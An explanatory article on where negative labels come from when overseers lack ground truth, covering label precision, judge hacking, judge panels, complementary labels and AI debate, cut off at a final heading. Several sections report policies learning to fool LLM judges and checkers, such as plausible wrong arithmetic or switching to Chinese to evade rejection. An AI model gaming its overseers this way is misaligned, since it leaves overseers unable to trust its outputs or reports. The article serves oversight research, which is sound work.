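# Where "This Is Wrong" Labels Come From When Overseers Lack Ground Truth

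## What a negative label is and why training needs it

A negative label is a judgment that an answer, step or option is wrong. AI developers use these labels in training and evaluation. In training, they score a language model's answers to many questions and adjust the model to make low-scoring answers less likely. The model being trained is called the policy. In evaluation, they count the wrong answers to decide whether the model is fit for use. Both uses need an overseer, the person or trusted system responsible for judging the output, and some link to ground truth, the correct answer whether or not anyone involved can find it.

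Researchers call a task verifiable when a program can check the answer, for example by comparing a sum with an answer key or running code against tests. Many other tasks have no such check. Suppose a model reads the records of a patient whose illness has puzzled a hospital for months, and diagnoses a rare metabolic disease. None of the doctors has ever seen a case, and they have no access to a decisive test. They still want to know whether to trust the diagnosis, and the model's developer wants to know whether to reward it. Any label has to come from an indirect source: a judge's own attempt at the case, an objection from a second model, a contradiction, a market price, agreement with other reports, or the patient's later history.

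### Four kinds of verdict

The simplest negative label marks a whole answer as wrong, such as a diagnosis of a disease the patient does not have. It does not show where the reasoning failed.

A narrower verdict judges a single step. "The model misread the enzyme level" marks one step as wrong but leaves open whether the diagnosis is correct, since a model can make a mistake and still reach the correct conclusion. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, points out that whether a correct answer with a faulty step deserves a reward depends on what the designer wants.

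A doctor may also be able to rule out a diagnosis without knowing the correct one. Ruling out Wilson's disease, for example, removes one candidate, which helps a lot if there are only two but very little if there are two hundred.

The weakest verdict is that at least one of several answers is wrong. Suppose a model is asked for a diagnosis twice and names two diseases that cannot both explain the symptoms. At least one answer must be wrong, but the contradiction does not show which, so penalising both could penalise the correct one.

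### Missed errors, false rejections and label precision

A source of labels can accept a wrong answer (a missed error) or label a correct answer as wrong (a false rejection). Label precision is the share of answers labeled wrong that are actually wrong.

Most papers use a different vocabulary, because they describe a checker by what it accepts. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, and Gupta and Joshi define a false positive as a wrong answer that earns a reward, and a false negative as a correct answer that earns none. A false positive in these papers is a missed error, and a false negative is a false rejection. "Precision" in these papers means the share of accepted answers that are correct, which can be high even when label precision is poor. Rule-based checkers of mathematical answers reach an acceptance precision of at least 0.99, according to Gupta and Joshi. Yet an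 audit of 226,000 rejected answers found that 38.5% of them were correct, which means label precision was about 61%.

Label precision depends on how accurate the source is and also on how often the policy errs. Take 1,000 answers of which 200 are wrong, and a source that flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones. It flags 160 wrong answers and 80 correct ones, so 160 of its 240 flags are true, or 67%. Now let the policy improve until only 50 answers in 1,000 are wrong. The same source flags 40 wrong answers and 95 correct ones, and 40 of its 135 flags are true, or 30%. In general, if a share w of the answers is wrong, and the source flags a share d of the wrong answers and a share f of the correct ones, then

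label precision = dw / (dw + f(1 − w)).

With these rates, false flags outnumber true ones when fewer than one answer in nine is wrong. If only 50 answers were wrong, the source would have to reject about 2% of correct answers instead of 10% to keep its precision at 67%. The doctors are worse off than this arithmetic suggests because they don't know w, d or f, and they would need cases with known answers to estimate d and f.

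### Why correct examples are not enough

Training a model only on correct answers, with no negative labels, can fail, and a line of theory that began with E. Mark Gold in 1967 explains why. In Gold's game, an adversary picks a language, which here means any set of strings, from a known family of candidates. The adversary then reveals the members of the language one at a time, in any order, so that each eventually appears. After every example, the learner names a candidate. It succeeds if from some point on it always names the right one. Gold showed that for many families no learner can succeed from correct examples alone, and in 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which families can be learned this way. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) stress in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that very few can.

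The difficulty is that correct examples can't rule out a candidate that is too large. Suppose the candidates are the set of all whole numbers and every set that leaves out exactly one of them. If the learner settles on "all numbers" after a million examples, the true set may still lack a number it hasn't seen, but if it never settles on "all numbers", it fails when that is the true set. The adversary can hold back a number until the learner guesses that it is missing, then reveal it and hold back another, and so on forever. A single negative example, such as "7 is not in the set", would identify the set immediately, because no candidate leaves out more than one number.

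Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, applied this game to the errors of language models. In their version the language K contains every true statement and the set G contains everything the model can output. The model hallucinates if G contains anything outside K. The detector watches a listing of K, may ask whether a given statement is in G, and must from some point on give the right verdict. They illustrate the rules with numbers, where candidate i is the set of multiples of i. If K is the even numbers, a model that outputs the multiples of 4 does not hallucinate, and a model that outputs the multiples of 3 does, because 3 is not even. (They present this family as an impossible case, which is a slip: the smallest number in the listing eventually reveals i.)

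Their first theorem is that detection from correct examples is possible for exactly those countable families whose languages a learner can identify in Gold's game. A learner that has identified K can detect errors by checking the model's outputs against K one by one. Conversely, a learner with a detector can identify K by running the detector on each candidate language as though that language were a model's output. The examples eliminate every candidate that lacks some true statement, and the detector eliminates every candidate that contains a false one, leaving only K. Detection is therefore as hard as identification, which is impossible for most families.

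The second theorem shows that detection becomes possible for every countable family if the detector sees every possible statement labelled true or false. The detector checks whether the model can output any statement labelled false, and reports a hallucination if it can. Kalavasis and colleagues proved a parallel result for generation. From correct examples alone, a large class of models cannot in general learn to produce all the valid statements and no invalid ones, but with negative examples this too becomes possible for every countable family. The requirement to produce all the valid statements matters, because Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan had already shown that correct examples suffice for a model that may stay within a narrow range of them.

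These theorems assume labels without mistakes, unlimited data and computing time, no prompts, and statements that are all clearly true or false. Most of these assumptions make detection easier, so they strengthen the impossibility result. But the possibility result eventually needs a correct label for every statement, which the doctors do not have. Karbasi and colleagues leave the case of noisy negative labels open.

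### Training on penalties alone

Negative labels also provide a surprising amount of the training signal in practice. In the standard method for verifiable tasks, a program gives each answer +1 if it matches the key and −1 if it does not. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, split this method into two versions, one that only rewarded correct answers and one that only penalised wrong answers. They trained two models on 7,500 mathematics problems from the MATH collection, sampling eight answers per problem, and compared the results with PPO and GRPO, two common algorithms that use both kinds of answer. The table shows the percentage of problems for which Qwen2.5-Math-7B got at least one attempt correct. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition.

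| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (PPO) | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

Penalties alone brought nearly the whole gain on the first attempt. They also preserved the model's variety, which rewards alone reduced.

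Zhu and colleagues explain this by tracing where the probability removed by a penalty goes. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. When a wrong answer contains a token of probability p, the penalty lowers that token's score in proportion to p(1 − p) and raises the score of every other token, of probability q, in proportion to pq. Suppose the model is about to name a disease and gives 50% to a wrong one, 30% to a second and 10% to a third. The penalty changes their scores by −0.25, +0.15 and +0.05, in arbitrary units. The second disease gains three times as much as the third because the model had already given it three times the probability. So if the true disease has almost no probability to begin with, penalising the wrong one will hardly help.

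The size of the effect is uncertain. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which random rewards improved the same Qwen model by 21.4 points on a subset of MATH, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, so improvement on MATH is weak evidence about the labels. Gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, which makes the AIME columns better evidence, but that competition has only 30 problems, and the gain at 256 attempts is equivalent to two of them. Performance also declined when Zhu and colleagues continued training with penalties alone for hundreds of steps.

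*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on three models, with different results. Qwen2.5-7B-Math improved, though less than when it trained on both kinds of answer. A version of DeepSeek-R1 got worse. Qwen3-8B-Base made no steady progress and ended up producing garbled text, because the penalties kept moving probability from likely tokens to irrelevant ones. Training with penalties seems to need some rewarded answers to stay stable.

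### Plausible errors teach more

Some wrong answers are more useful for training than others. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) trained one copy of a model on correct answers to school science questions and another copy on wrong answers, then chose among the options by the difference between the two copies' scores. For the question "Which substance is a compound?", the wrong answer could be a near miss ("salt water"), an answer to some other science question, or unrelated text ("is playing the piano"). Training on correct answers alone gave 66% accuracy. Adding unrelated text as wrong answers raised it to about 70%, and near misses helped most, raising it to 81%. All the tests were multiple choice, so they don't show whether a model would write better answers.

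Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, tested the idea on written solutions. They trained a separate model to produce coherent mathematical reasoning that ends in a wrong answer, then paired correct solutions with these wrong ones, which served as examples of what to avoid. Across three models, the average score on seven benchmarks rose by 0.2 to 0.6 points over ordinary reinforcement learning. Using wrong answers from ordinary sampling instead, which are easier to spot, lowered the average for all three models, once by almost four points. The gains are small, but they are in the same direction as the earlier result.

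When an overseer lacks ground truth and relies on an indirect source of labels, the errors most useful for training are the ones that source is most likely to miss. In one example from Di and colleagues, a model trained to score reasoning gave a plausible wrong solution 3.34, the correct solution 3.21 and an ordinary wrong solution −3.13.

### What labelling mistakes do to the policy

When an overseer misses an error, training rewards the flaw and the policy becomes more likely to repeat it. When an overseer rejects a good answer, training makes that answer less likely and the alternatives more likely, including some that are wrong. Di and colleagues saw this second effect when they stopped requiring that the solutions they labelled "wrong" actually be wrong. The trained model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks fell to 27.0, below its score of 33.3 before any of this training.

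Rad and colleagues tested the effect of both mistakes by training a small model to write Python programs and corrupting the test verdicts at random. The model solved 12.8% of problems before training and 20.8% after training on clean verdicts. With 20% of errors missed and 10% of correct programs rejected, the same rates as the source in the base-rate example, it reached 18.6%. Their analysis predicts this improvement from J, the chance that a correct answer passes minus the chance that a wrong one does. Training improves the model when J is positive and degrades it when J is negative. At these error rates, J is 0.7 whether 200 or 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, so purely random mistakes can leave a usable training signal even when most flags are false.

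Rejecting correct programs and missing errors do not harm the model equally. At J = 0.3, the model ended at 16.0% with a checker that rejected 70% of correct programs and missed no errors, and at 14.6% with one that missed 70% of errors and rejected no correct programs.

However, real sources seldom err at random. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) inverted every verdict in a random 20% of the answer groups and lost less than one point on average, though the confidence interval includes a loss of almost three. When they replaced the tests with a small language model judge, the best score dropped from 0.900 to 0.704. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports that systematic mistakes can slow training, stall it or make it collapse, and that neither the overall error rate nor J predicts which will happen.

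A policy can learn the pattern in a checker's errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a test in which a checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and the policy's real accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. False rejections can also teach a policy to evade the checker. When a checker rejected correct answers in English, the policy began answering in Chinese.

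## Rejection by a single judge

The easiest way to get a negative label is to show a judge the question and the answer and ask whether the answer is right. The judge is usually a language model, and sometimes it is the same model that wrote the answer. This method needs no answer key and can be applied to any question. But a judge that lacks the correct answer can only assess whether an answer looks correct, so training rewards the policy for answers that look correct. Researchers call the result judge hacking, in which the policy learns to get its answers accepted without making them more correct.

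### Training against a judge that sees the answer

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this effect on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. A small Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each training question and graded them itself without the answer key. Zhou then trained the model to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected, and ran this cycle twice. The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20% and left many errors to catch during grading. Zhou used the answer key only to audit the model's answers and grades.

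Before training, the judge accepted 72% of the answers to 1,319 test problems, and 21% were correct. After training, it accepted 94%, and 20% were correct. The new wrong answers were neatly laid out and shorter on average than the old ones, but their arithmetic was wrong. When Zhou instead rewarded agreement with the answer key and changed nothing else, accuracy rose by three points and the judge's pass rate did not inflate. The inflation therefore came from rewarding the judge's verdicts.

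The gap between the pass rate and the accuracy follows from the judge's two kinds of mistake. Let a be the policy's accuracy, m the judge's missed-error rate and r its false-rejection rate. The judge passes a share 1 − r of the correct answers and a share m of the wrong ones, so

pass rate = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)m.

Subtracting a from both sides gives

gap = (1 − a)m − ar.

In one of Zhou's three runs, the trained policy's answers gave m = 0.906 and r = 0.035. With accuracy at about 0.20, the gap is 0.80 × 0.906 − 0.20 × 0.035, or about 0.72, close to the average of 0.74 over the three runs. Since m cannot exceed 1, the gap cannot exceed 1 − a. A policy that is usually right has few errors to disguise, and Zhou's results follow this pattern:

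| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K, no written reasoning | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K, no written reasoning | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B, a variant of GSM8K, with written reasoning | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 0.89 | 0.11 | −0.04 |

The last gap is negative because the judge rejected more correct answers than it accepted wrong ones.

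Today's strongest models rarely fail at grade-school maths, and Zhou had to suppress the model's reasoning to produce so many errors. But low accuracy also occurs naturally on harder tasks. A 1.7-billion-parameter model that could reason freely solved about 30% of a set of recent programming problems, and as its own judge it missed 45% of the wrong programs before any training. Picking the program that the judge rated highest of 16 raised the gap from 0.20 to 0.59, while the share of programs that passed their tests rose only from 27% to 29%. But hacking appeared in only three of five runs when Zhou repeated the self-play experiment with a Gemma model.

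The judge's negative labels stayed mostly correct. Out of 1,000 answers from the trained policy, about 800 are wrong. The judge rejects about 75 of these and 7 correct ones, so about 91% of its rejections are still right. But it also accepts about 725 wrong answers, so an overseer who checked only the rejected answers would see few of its mistakes.

J, the chance that a correct answer passes minus the chance that a wrong one does, fell from 0.31 to 0.06. It never became negative, so the policy should have improved if the judge's mistakes had been random. The policy did not improve, because training steered it towards errors that the judge misses.

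### Stronger judges

A better judge helps, but not reliably. Zhou showed the same answers to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge that was not used in training. It accepted 57% of the wrong answers from before training and 77% of those from after.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small policies on GSM8K against eight judges, in 12 pairings. The judges answered yes or no without reasoning, and Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers at the start. The table shows the results for the smaller policy, which began at 33% accuracy.

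| Judge (parameters) | Missed errors before training | Missed errors late in training | Policy's accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2 (1 billion) | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo-2 (7 billion) | 27% | 89% | 21% |

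Within each family, the larger judge held up better. Across families, size poorly predicted how many errors a judge would miss. The three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended up missing between 47% and 89% of errors. A test before training was also only a rough predictor. Three judges began by missing 27% or 28% of errors and ended up missing between 76% and 89%.

None of the 12 pairings raised the policy's average accuracy by more than four points. Wang also trained both policies on the answer key, which raised the larger one's accuracy by about five points but produced no clear gain for the smaller one. So the judges may not be why the smaller policy failed to improve. But they did cause its accuracy to collapse to 9% or 2%, because it stayed at 32% when the policy was trained on the key.

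The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge missed a simple addition error in one of the answers it accepted. In the problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, then added them up to 31 instead of 41.

Wang found some evidence that judge hacking depends more on the judge's own quality than on how far its ability exceeds the policy's, contrary to what some researchers expect. A judge six times the size of its policy was hacked 2.6 times sooner than a stronger judge that was only five times the size of its policy. But 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved about as many problems as the policy did, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges supervising a more capable model.

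### Panels of judges

A panel of judges can also miss many errors, even though an answer that fools one model may not fool another. Zhou formed a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models that accepted an answer only if all three did. The panel missed 44% of the errors from before self-play and 55% of those from after it. The second figure comes from the most favourable run, and the average over three runs was 65%. Training the policy directly against the panel raised the share of errors that the panel missed from 41% to 73%. The share missed by a fourth judge that took no part in the training rose from 56% to 85%.

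A small example shows why the panel adds so little. Suppose that half of a policy's wrong answers look plausible and half do not, and that each of two judges accepts 90% of the plausible ones and 10% of the others, deciding independently within each group. Each judge alone misses 50% of the errors. The panel misses an error only when both judges accept it, which happens for 81% of the plausible errors and 1% of the others. It therefore misses 41% overall, compared with 25% if the judges' mistakes were unrelated. If training then makes all the wrong answers plausible, the panel misses 81%, although neither judge has changed.

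Zhou proves a general version. Let s be how plausible a wrong answer looks, and let qᵢ(s) be the probability that judge i accepts it, which rises with s. If the judges' mistakes are independent given s, a panel of three that must agree unanimously accepts the answer with probability q₁(s) × q₂(s) × q₃(s). When every qᵢ(s) approaches 1, so does the product. The same holds for majority votes, averages and any other rule under which an extra vote to accept never counts against an answer. A policy can therefore make any such panel easier to fool just by making its errors more plausible.

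The argument assumes that the judges respond to the same signal, but real judges do so only partly. Wang found that errors learned against the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge hardly fooled a Llama judge, while some errors learned against the two larger Qwen2.5 judges did fool it. A panel can therefore catch errors that exploit one model's quirks. To catch errors that look plausible to every judge, the panel needs at least one member with other evidence, such as the result of running a program or an objection from an opponent.

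### Answering before judging

The judge can also produce such evidence itself by solving the problem, but asking it to do so is not enough. Zhou's basic instructions told the judge to solve each problem independently. Even when a stricter version told it to recompute the answer and reject when uncertain, the judge accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers.

Missed errors fell from 71.9% to 1.2% when the judge had to write down its own answer first and accept the candidate, the answer under review, only if the two matched. The candidate was in view the whole time. The sample had only 128 answers, so 1.2% means about one missed error, but a larger test gave a similar result. In that test, which covered all 1,319 problems, Zhou hid the candidate until the judge had answered. The judge missed about 1% of errors both before and after self-play, and it accepted 97% of correct answers. The same model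 had missed 91% of errors when it simply graded the answers. It could solve 93% of the problems, but seeing a finished answer first had biased its grading.

There is a simple limit on how many errors such a judge can miss. If it reaches its own answer independently, it accepts a wrong candidate only when it makes the same mistake. It must therefore be wrong itself, which gives

missed-error rate ≤ 1 − the judge's solving accuracy,

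where the accuracy refers to the problems that the policy got wrong. A judge that solves 93% of them can miss at most 7% of errors. The measured rate was lower because two solvers who are both wrong usually reach different answers. The bound also provides a test of independence. The judge with the stricter instructions missed 71.9% of errors, ten times the limit, so the candidate must have influenced what it presented as its own solution. An overseer could run the same test on any set of problems with known answers.

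Zhou also used the independent verdicts as the training reward. Over three runs, the judge caught all of the roughly 380 wrong answers, so the policy found no way to hack the judge, but its accuracy at maths did not improve.

### When the judge cannot solve the problem

The rule rejects correct answers to problems that the judge cannot solve, though this barely shows in grades on easy maths. The judge accepts a correct candidate only if its own answer is also correct, so its false-rejection rate is 1 minus its solving accuracy on the problems that the policy got right.

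Suppose a policy gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and the judge can solve only 10% of the problems but never makes the same mistake as the policy. The judge rejects all 200 wrong answers, so its missed-error rate is zero, but it also rejects 720 of the 800 correct ones. Its label precision is 22%, compared with 20% for an overseer who labelled every answer as wrong. The doctors in the earlier example would likewise reject the correct diagnosis under this rule, because none of them would have named the rare metabolic disease. Training on such labels penalises the policy for correct answers to problems the judge can't solve.

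A weak judge may not catch the errors. Under the bound, a judge that solves 10% of the problems could miss up to 90% of errors, and its miss rate could approach 90% if it tends to make the same mistakes as the policy. For example, doctors and models might both diagnose a common disease when the patient has a different one with similar symptoms.

The rule also needs answers that a program can match exactly. Numbers are easy to compare, but "Wilson's disease" and "hepatolenticular degeneration" are two names for one illness, and two correct programs may have almost no code in common. In Zhou's programming test, the judge sketched its own solution before deciding whether the candidate was right. This reduced the gap for an 8-billion-parameter judge from 0.38 to 0.23 when it chose among 16 programs. For the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, it increased the gap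 from 0.59 to 0.64. Answering first is therefore a good remedy when the judge can solve the task, but the overseer most needs help with tasks that are too hard for it.

### Specialists who can rule out an option

A cardiologist may be sure that a patient does not have heart disease without knowing what the patient does have. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses this kind of knowledge to measure a model's accuracy.

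The method applies to questions with K possible answers, each within the field of a different specialist. For each question, the overseer picks one of the K specialists at random and asks whether the correct answer lies in that specialist's field. A "yes" identifies the correct answer, while a "no" gives what researchers call a complementary label, which only rules out one option.

The overseer then counts how often the model avoided the option that the specialist ruled out. Call this share q. A model with accuracy A always avoids the ruled-out option when it is right. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong options, and the specialist is equally likely to have ruled out any of them, so it hits the ruled-out one with probability 1/(K − 1). Therefore

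1 − q = (1 − A)/(K − 1),

and solving for A gives

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

Suppose there are four options and the model avoids 900 of 1,000 ruled-out options. Then q = 0.9 and A = 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. The correction matters because a model that is always wrong would still avoid two thirds of the ruled-out options.

In this example, 300 of the model's answers are wrong, but only 100 of them receive a negative label. If the specialists make no mistakes, those labels have perfect precision but miss two thirds of the errors. The method is therefore better suited to measuring a model's overall accuracy than to finding its individual mistakes.

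Ruled-out options also carry less information than correct answers. Yin and colleagues show that matching the precision of one ordinary label takes 1 + (K − 2)/A complementary labels. With four options and an accuracy of 0.7, this is 1 + 2/0.7, or about 3.9, so the 1,000 complementary labels are equivalent to about 260 ordinary ones. Choosing specialists at random would also produce about 333 "yes" answers for every 1,000 "no" answers. The "yes" answers are ordinary labels, so in this example they carry more information than the 1,000 "no" answers. The same is true for any number of options unless the model is always right, when the two are equal. The method therefore relies heavily on specialists recognising the correct answer when it falls in their field.

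Specialists' mistakes distort the estimate. Suppose the true accuracy is 0.7 but 5% of the ruled-out options are correct, perhaps because a specialist failed to recognise a rare disease. Then q falls from 0.90 to 0.87, and the formula multiplies the difference by three, giving an estimated accuracy of 0.61. This multiplier grows with the number of options.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on medical abstracts sorted by type of disease and on Japanese financial reports sorted into 16 industries. They generated the "yes" and "no" answers from the known labels instead of asking specialists, so the tests show that the statistics work but not that real specialists are reliable. On the medical abstracts, the model's estimated accuracy was 70.4% using ordinary labels, with a standard error of about 1.0 point. It was 68.8% using complementary labels alone and 69.7% using both, with a standard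 error of 0.7 points for the combined estimate.

The financial reports were harder because there were more options and the model was less accurate. At an accuracy of 20% with 16 options, it takes 71 complementary labels to match one ordinary label. On the original set of 496 reports, complementary labels alone gave an accuracy estimate of 10.8% with a standard error of 16.5 points, too imprecise to be useful. On an enlarged set of 3,269 reports, they gave 26.6% with a standard error of 5.9 points, compared with 21.7% from ordinary labels.

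The researchers also used complementary labels to improve a system without training the model itself. Two automatic search programs, ADAS and AFlow, proposed workflows in which a language model handles a question in several steps, and the researchers kept the workflows that scored best on the labels. These workflows beat hand-designed ones on medical abstracts, graduate-level science questions and mathematics. This shows that the labels can guide a search, but it remains unclear how much better correct answers would have guided it. The search was also noisy. Using A instead of q as the score does not change how two workflows rank on the same labels, yet it changed the final accuracy of ADAS from 61.6% to 67.8% on medical abstracts and from 47.2% to 42.4% on the science questions.

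The random choice of specialist is essential. If specialists only ruled out obviously wrong options, the model would avoid nearly all of them, and the formula would give an accuracy close to 100% whatever the model's true accuracy. The questions also need a fixed list of options that includes the correct one. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open problems can be put in this form. For example, to find a software fault, one could ask the engineers responsible for each component whether the fault is in theirs. The hospital could similarly ask each department whether the patient's disease is one it treats, provided that the disease belongs to one of the departments and that the department's doctors would recognise it.

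### Judging open-ended work

Some work, such as a research proposal, has no list of options and no fact that would settle whether it is good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels on 60% of 92 pairs. The estimate for other human researchers was 77%, and random guessing would score 50%.

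A model wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers reading each proposal. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before these discussions, one researcher's preference matched another's only 53% of the time. Afterward, the preferences that researchers still held with strong confidence matched those of researchers outside the discussion 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, which raised the estimated agreement to 77%. That figure therefore applies to the clearest cases. On a typical pair of proposals, a single researcher's verdict that one is worse would be little better than chance.

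Recordings of the discussions help to explain why. In 17% of cases a researcher had misread the proposal, which a second reading can fix. But 23% came from different expectations about what would work, and 21% from different views of how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count. The last group may have no correct answer. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough resources to judge well, since the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and the models used few tokens and could not search the web. The ten-minute figure matches the timetable, which gave researchers 90 minutes to read 15 proposals and 60 minutes to discuss them.

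The models' errors were partly systematic. Changing the order of the two proposals shifted some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they, like the researchers, had been instructed not to. Fable 5 agreed with the labels on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it agreed on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. When the researchers hid the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs.

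Fable 5 improved with more thinking, from 48% at low effort to 60% at its highest setting. No other model improved with effort in both formats tested. With 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the benchmark cannot rank the models reliably. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

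## Debate and critique as sources of error labels

Doctors who cannot tell whether a model's diagnosis is right, and could not have made it themselves, may still be able to check a specific objection to it. If a second model objects that the diagnosis assumes a high enzyme level, but the laboratory measured a normal one on three days, the doctors can look up those results and answer a smaller question that bears on the diagnosis.

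In the simplest procedure, the model whose answer needs a label, called the proposer, answers a question. A critic, often a second copy of the same model, reads the answer and says whether it agrees and why. A judge, which is a weaker model or a person, reads the question, the answer and the criticism, and decides whether the answer is correct. In some versions, the proposer and the critic can reply to each other before the judge decides. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, call this procedure proposer-critic debate.

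Most earlier experiments instead gave two debaters opposing answers and asked the judge to pick a winner. One debater then has to defend a false answer whatever it believes, whereas a critic in the newer format may agree with the proposer. Picking one answer also marks the other as wrong, which is valid only if one of the two is right.

The usual baseline for debate is consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer with no opponent. Some experimenters assign the consultant its answer, which is false half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%. Others let the model defend its own answer (open consultancy), so a judge who always believes it is right as often as the model. Open consultancy is therefore the harder baseline to beat when the model is good.

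### Why a lie should be hard to defend

The case for debate goes back to a 2018 paper. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) claims that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Its argument has four premises. First, the game is zero-sum, so each debater gains by exposing falsehoods in the other's case. Second, a single flaw is enough to lose, even if the rest of the case is sound. Third, defending a false claim requires further false claims, which the opponent can attack until the dispute reaches a statement the judge can check. Fourth, the debaters are equally able, because a much stronger liar might tell lies that its opponent could not refute. If all four hold, a liar must defend every part of a false story while the opponent needs to refute only one, so honesty is the winning strategy.

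Counting primes shows how the narrowing works. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. Bob makes her split the total, and she says four are below 8 and three are from 8 to 15. The first count is right, so Bob challenges the second. She splits it into one from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges the count of two. Two splits later she has to claim that 15 is prime, and the judge only has to notice that 15 is 3 × 5. Each challenge halves the range, so exposing a false count of the primes below a million would take about 20 challenges.

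Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to quick computations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. With a single debater, the judge can settle only problems in NP, the class of problems whose answers come with a short proof.

Irving and colleagues doubted that human judges would always meet the third premise. A judge may refuse to give up a false belief even when both debaters reject it. The last statement in a dispute may involve concepts that the judge doesn't understand. Some conclusions, often including medical diagnoses, depend on many weak clues, none of them decisive. They suggested that debaters state their confidence in each clue, so that an opponent can attack only the overstated ones, but they had not tested this. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored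 in AI Debate?* (2019) similarly argues that misleading arguments may let a compelling lie beat the correct answer in debates over questions such as which immigration policy is better.

The rule that one flaw loses the debate can also cause false rejections when a correct answer rests on a faulty step. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes trial debates on olympiad mathematics in which models often reached correct answers through nonsensical steps.

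### How much of the debate the judge must read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how little a judge needs to read. It defines Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits, from the input and transcript together, that a judge must read to reach the right verdict whenever the honest side plays well.

Their main technique is cross-examination. Any computation on a fixed number of bits can be laid out as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob then names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. For a circuit with s gates, the judge reads Bob's choice, which takes log₂ s bits, and then the gate's output and its two inputs. Therefore

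bits read ≤ log₂ s + 3.

For a circuit of a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits, although Alice has written a million. The same method reduces what the judge must read in longer debates. Alice writes out the working the judge would have done, and Bob points to a mistake in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that, for every problem debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the input.

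The estimate that a judge must read around 20 bits of a million-bit input, whatever the problem, is only a minimum. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each based on those already read, can consult at most about 2ᵏ different positions across all possible debates, so a problem in which every bit of an n-bit input matters requires reading at least log₂ n bits. The upper limit depends on the problem. If the circuit has n² gates, the formula allows up to 43 bits for the same million-bit input.

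The result assumes an idealised debate in which the debaters have unlimited computing power and know exactly how the judge works. Bob always finds the faulty gate, though a real critic may be unable to. The judge never misreads a gate, and no gate depends on what a person would value. The hospital's doctors could use this kind of check only if someone could write the diagnosis as a chain of small inferences, each of which a doctor can judge correctly without following the rest.

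### Tests on code and logic puzzles

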